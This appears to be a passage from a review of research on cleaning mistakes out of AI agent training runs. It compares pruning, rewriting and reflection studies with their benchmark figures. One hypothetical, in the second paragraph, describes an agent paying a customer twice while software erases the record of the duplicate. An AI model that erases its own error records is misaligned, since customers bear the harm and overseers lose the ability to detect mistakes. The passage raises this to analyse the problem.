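Cleaning only the training data leaves the agent unprepared for histories that contain its own errors. If the software also deletes errors at run time, later histories resemble the training data again. The agent then has to cope with an error only until it fixes the error or the software deletes it. It still needs some recovery skill, but it no longer has to work through a long history of old failures.

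This works only if the software can detect the failure and the failure has no effects outside the agent's history. A Python script that crashes during a calculation usually meets both conditions. In the spreadsheet example, the command that emptied the file produced no error message, so the software would not detect the failure. If an agent sends a payment twice and the software deletes one transfer from the agent's history, the customer has still paid twice, and the agent no longer has the record it would need to notice the mistake.

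In a small follow-up, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 of its own successful runs, all of which the software had pruned. With pruning turned off during testing, the model's score rose from 62.1 to 68.4 percent on AIME 2024, from 51.9 to 55.9 percent on AIME 2025, and from 31.0 to 35.5 percent on BeyondAIME. It is unclear whether pruning mistakes from the runs caused the improvement, because the comparison does not include a model fine-tuned on the same runs with the mistakes left in.

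### Rewriting poor runs before training

AutoTraj cleans much more heavily by having a second model rewrite whole runs. In *Guided by Trajectories*, Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026) collected two runs on each of 10,000 questions that require a search engine or code. They kept 5,938 good runs and had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrite the rest. This produced another 7,178 acceptable runs, most of them from runs that had ended with a wrong answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student on all 13,116 runs and then with reinforcement learning. The student averaged 34.4 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 32.0 percent for the best competing method.

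The rewriting itself seems to have contributed little to the fine-tuned model. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned one model on all the runs, with the bad ones rewritten, and another on the original good runs alone. The first averaged 28.84 percent over four benchmarks and the second 28.77 percent. The first scored 0.3 to 1.8 points higher on three benchmarks and one problem lower on AIME 2024. It also trained on more than twice as many runs. This comparison tests rewriting bad runs against discarding them. Neither model trained on the bad runs in their original form, so the result is weak evidence about the value of keeping mistakes.

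The rule for what counts as a good run also works against recovery. It scores each run with the right answer from 0 to 1, and 0.4 of that depends on confidence. A run that contains a word such as "maybe", "perhaps" or "recheck" loses the whole 0.4, so it can score at most 0.6, below the required 0.86. If an agent doubts a result, checks it and finds a mistake, the rule therefore always marks its run for rewriting. Gong and colleagues report the student's accuracy and length but not whether it still checks its work. The student's runs averaged 251 tokens, against 1,079 for the competing method.

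### Better first answers without better correction

Training on runs that contain mistakes can raise success without improving recovery. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied models that solve mathematics problems by reasoning at length, without tools. These models often keep checking an answer after they reach it, and the paper calls everything after the first answer "reflection". In eight models, more than 90 percent of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong one.

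They then fine-tuned two models on solutions that stopped at the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each of the six training sets had 28 million tokens. Models trained on the longest solutions beat those trained on the shortest by an average of 4.05 points, although their training set covered half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and reflection for 0.3. The longer solutions may have helped by showing several ways to solve each problem.

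A second experiment comes closer to testing the effect of cleaning. For each of about 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues had one solution in which the model corrected a wrong answer and another in which it only confirmed right ones. They varied the share of problems for which the student's training data included the correction. The fix rate below is the chance that the model's next answer after a wrong one is right.

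| Problems with a correction | Llama-3.1-8B, fix rate | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, fix rate | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| Half | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| All | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Showing corrections made no clear difference to either measure, which is good evidence that adding examples of correction does not necessarily teach a model to correct itself. However, the "none" set was not free of mistakes, because the experiment would not count a slip that a model fixed before reaching its first answer. The models also had no outside feedback, whereas an agent can read an error message or look at a file. Finding one's own mistakes without such feedback is harder, and Wu and colleagues likewise found that small models often failed to do it.

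If longer, messier runs lead to better first attempts, the studies in which keeping mistakes raised task success do not show that a student has learned to recover.

### When cleaning should help

Four features of these experiments could explain why removing mistakes helped, while students in *RS-Claw-Evolution* did better with the mistakes left in. Researchers have directly tested only one of these features, and only in small models.

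**Harmless errors.** Removing mistakes may have helped partly because the errors were harmless. When code for a calculation fails, the model can usually rewrite it without having to undo anything, and the fix seldom depends on information found only in the error message. This cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the tool errors in *RS-Claw-Evolution* were probably harmless too. No study has tested it by applying the same cleaning method to tasks with and without lasting side effects.

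**Short tasks.** AutoTraj allows at most three tool calls in each run it collects, and the unmodified Qwen3-8B averaged about eight tool calls on the AIME problems, whereas the terminal runs that Zou and colleagues collected average more than 50 turns. The two-state model suggests why task length matters. With a 1 percent chance of error per step and no recovery, an agent spends an average of 0.15 of 5 steps off track. Halving the error rate lowers that to 0.075, and adding a 50 percent chance of recovery at each step instead lowers it to 0.080, so the two changes are about equally useful. In the earlier 50-step example, recovery was far more useful. Qin and colleagues tested the effect of task length by changing the depth of Countdown and Sudoku, and their results mostly support the model's prediction. No one has yet done the equivalent experiment with agents.

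In *CLEANER*, the model continues to train on its own runs, so it keeps making new mistakes and has to fix them before the software can roll them back. If it lost that ability, more errors would stay in its runs and its rewards would probably fall. Fine-tuning a student once on a fixed set of clean runs would not reveal such a loss. The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues suggests that higher success does not require continued training, since one round of fine-tuning was enough, though on runs that the model had produced itself. A proper test would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same cleaned data and continue with reinforcement learning on only one.

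**Success as the main measure.** *CLEANER*, *PRUNETIR* and AutoTraj judge their models mainly by final answers, and none of them measures recovery from a fixed set of errors. Cleaning could have lowered both ε and r in these models and still raised their scores. This is the easiest of the four to check, because the models already exist. Researchers could give the *CLEANER* model and its baseline the same histories ending in failed code, turn rollback off, and count how often each reaches the right answer.
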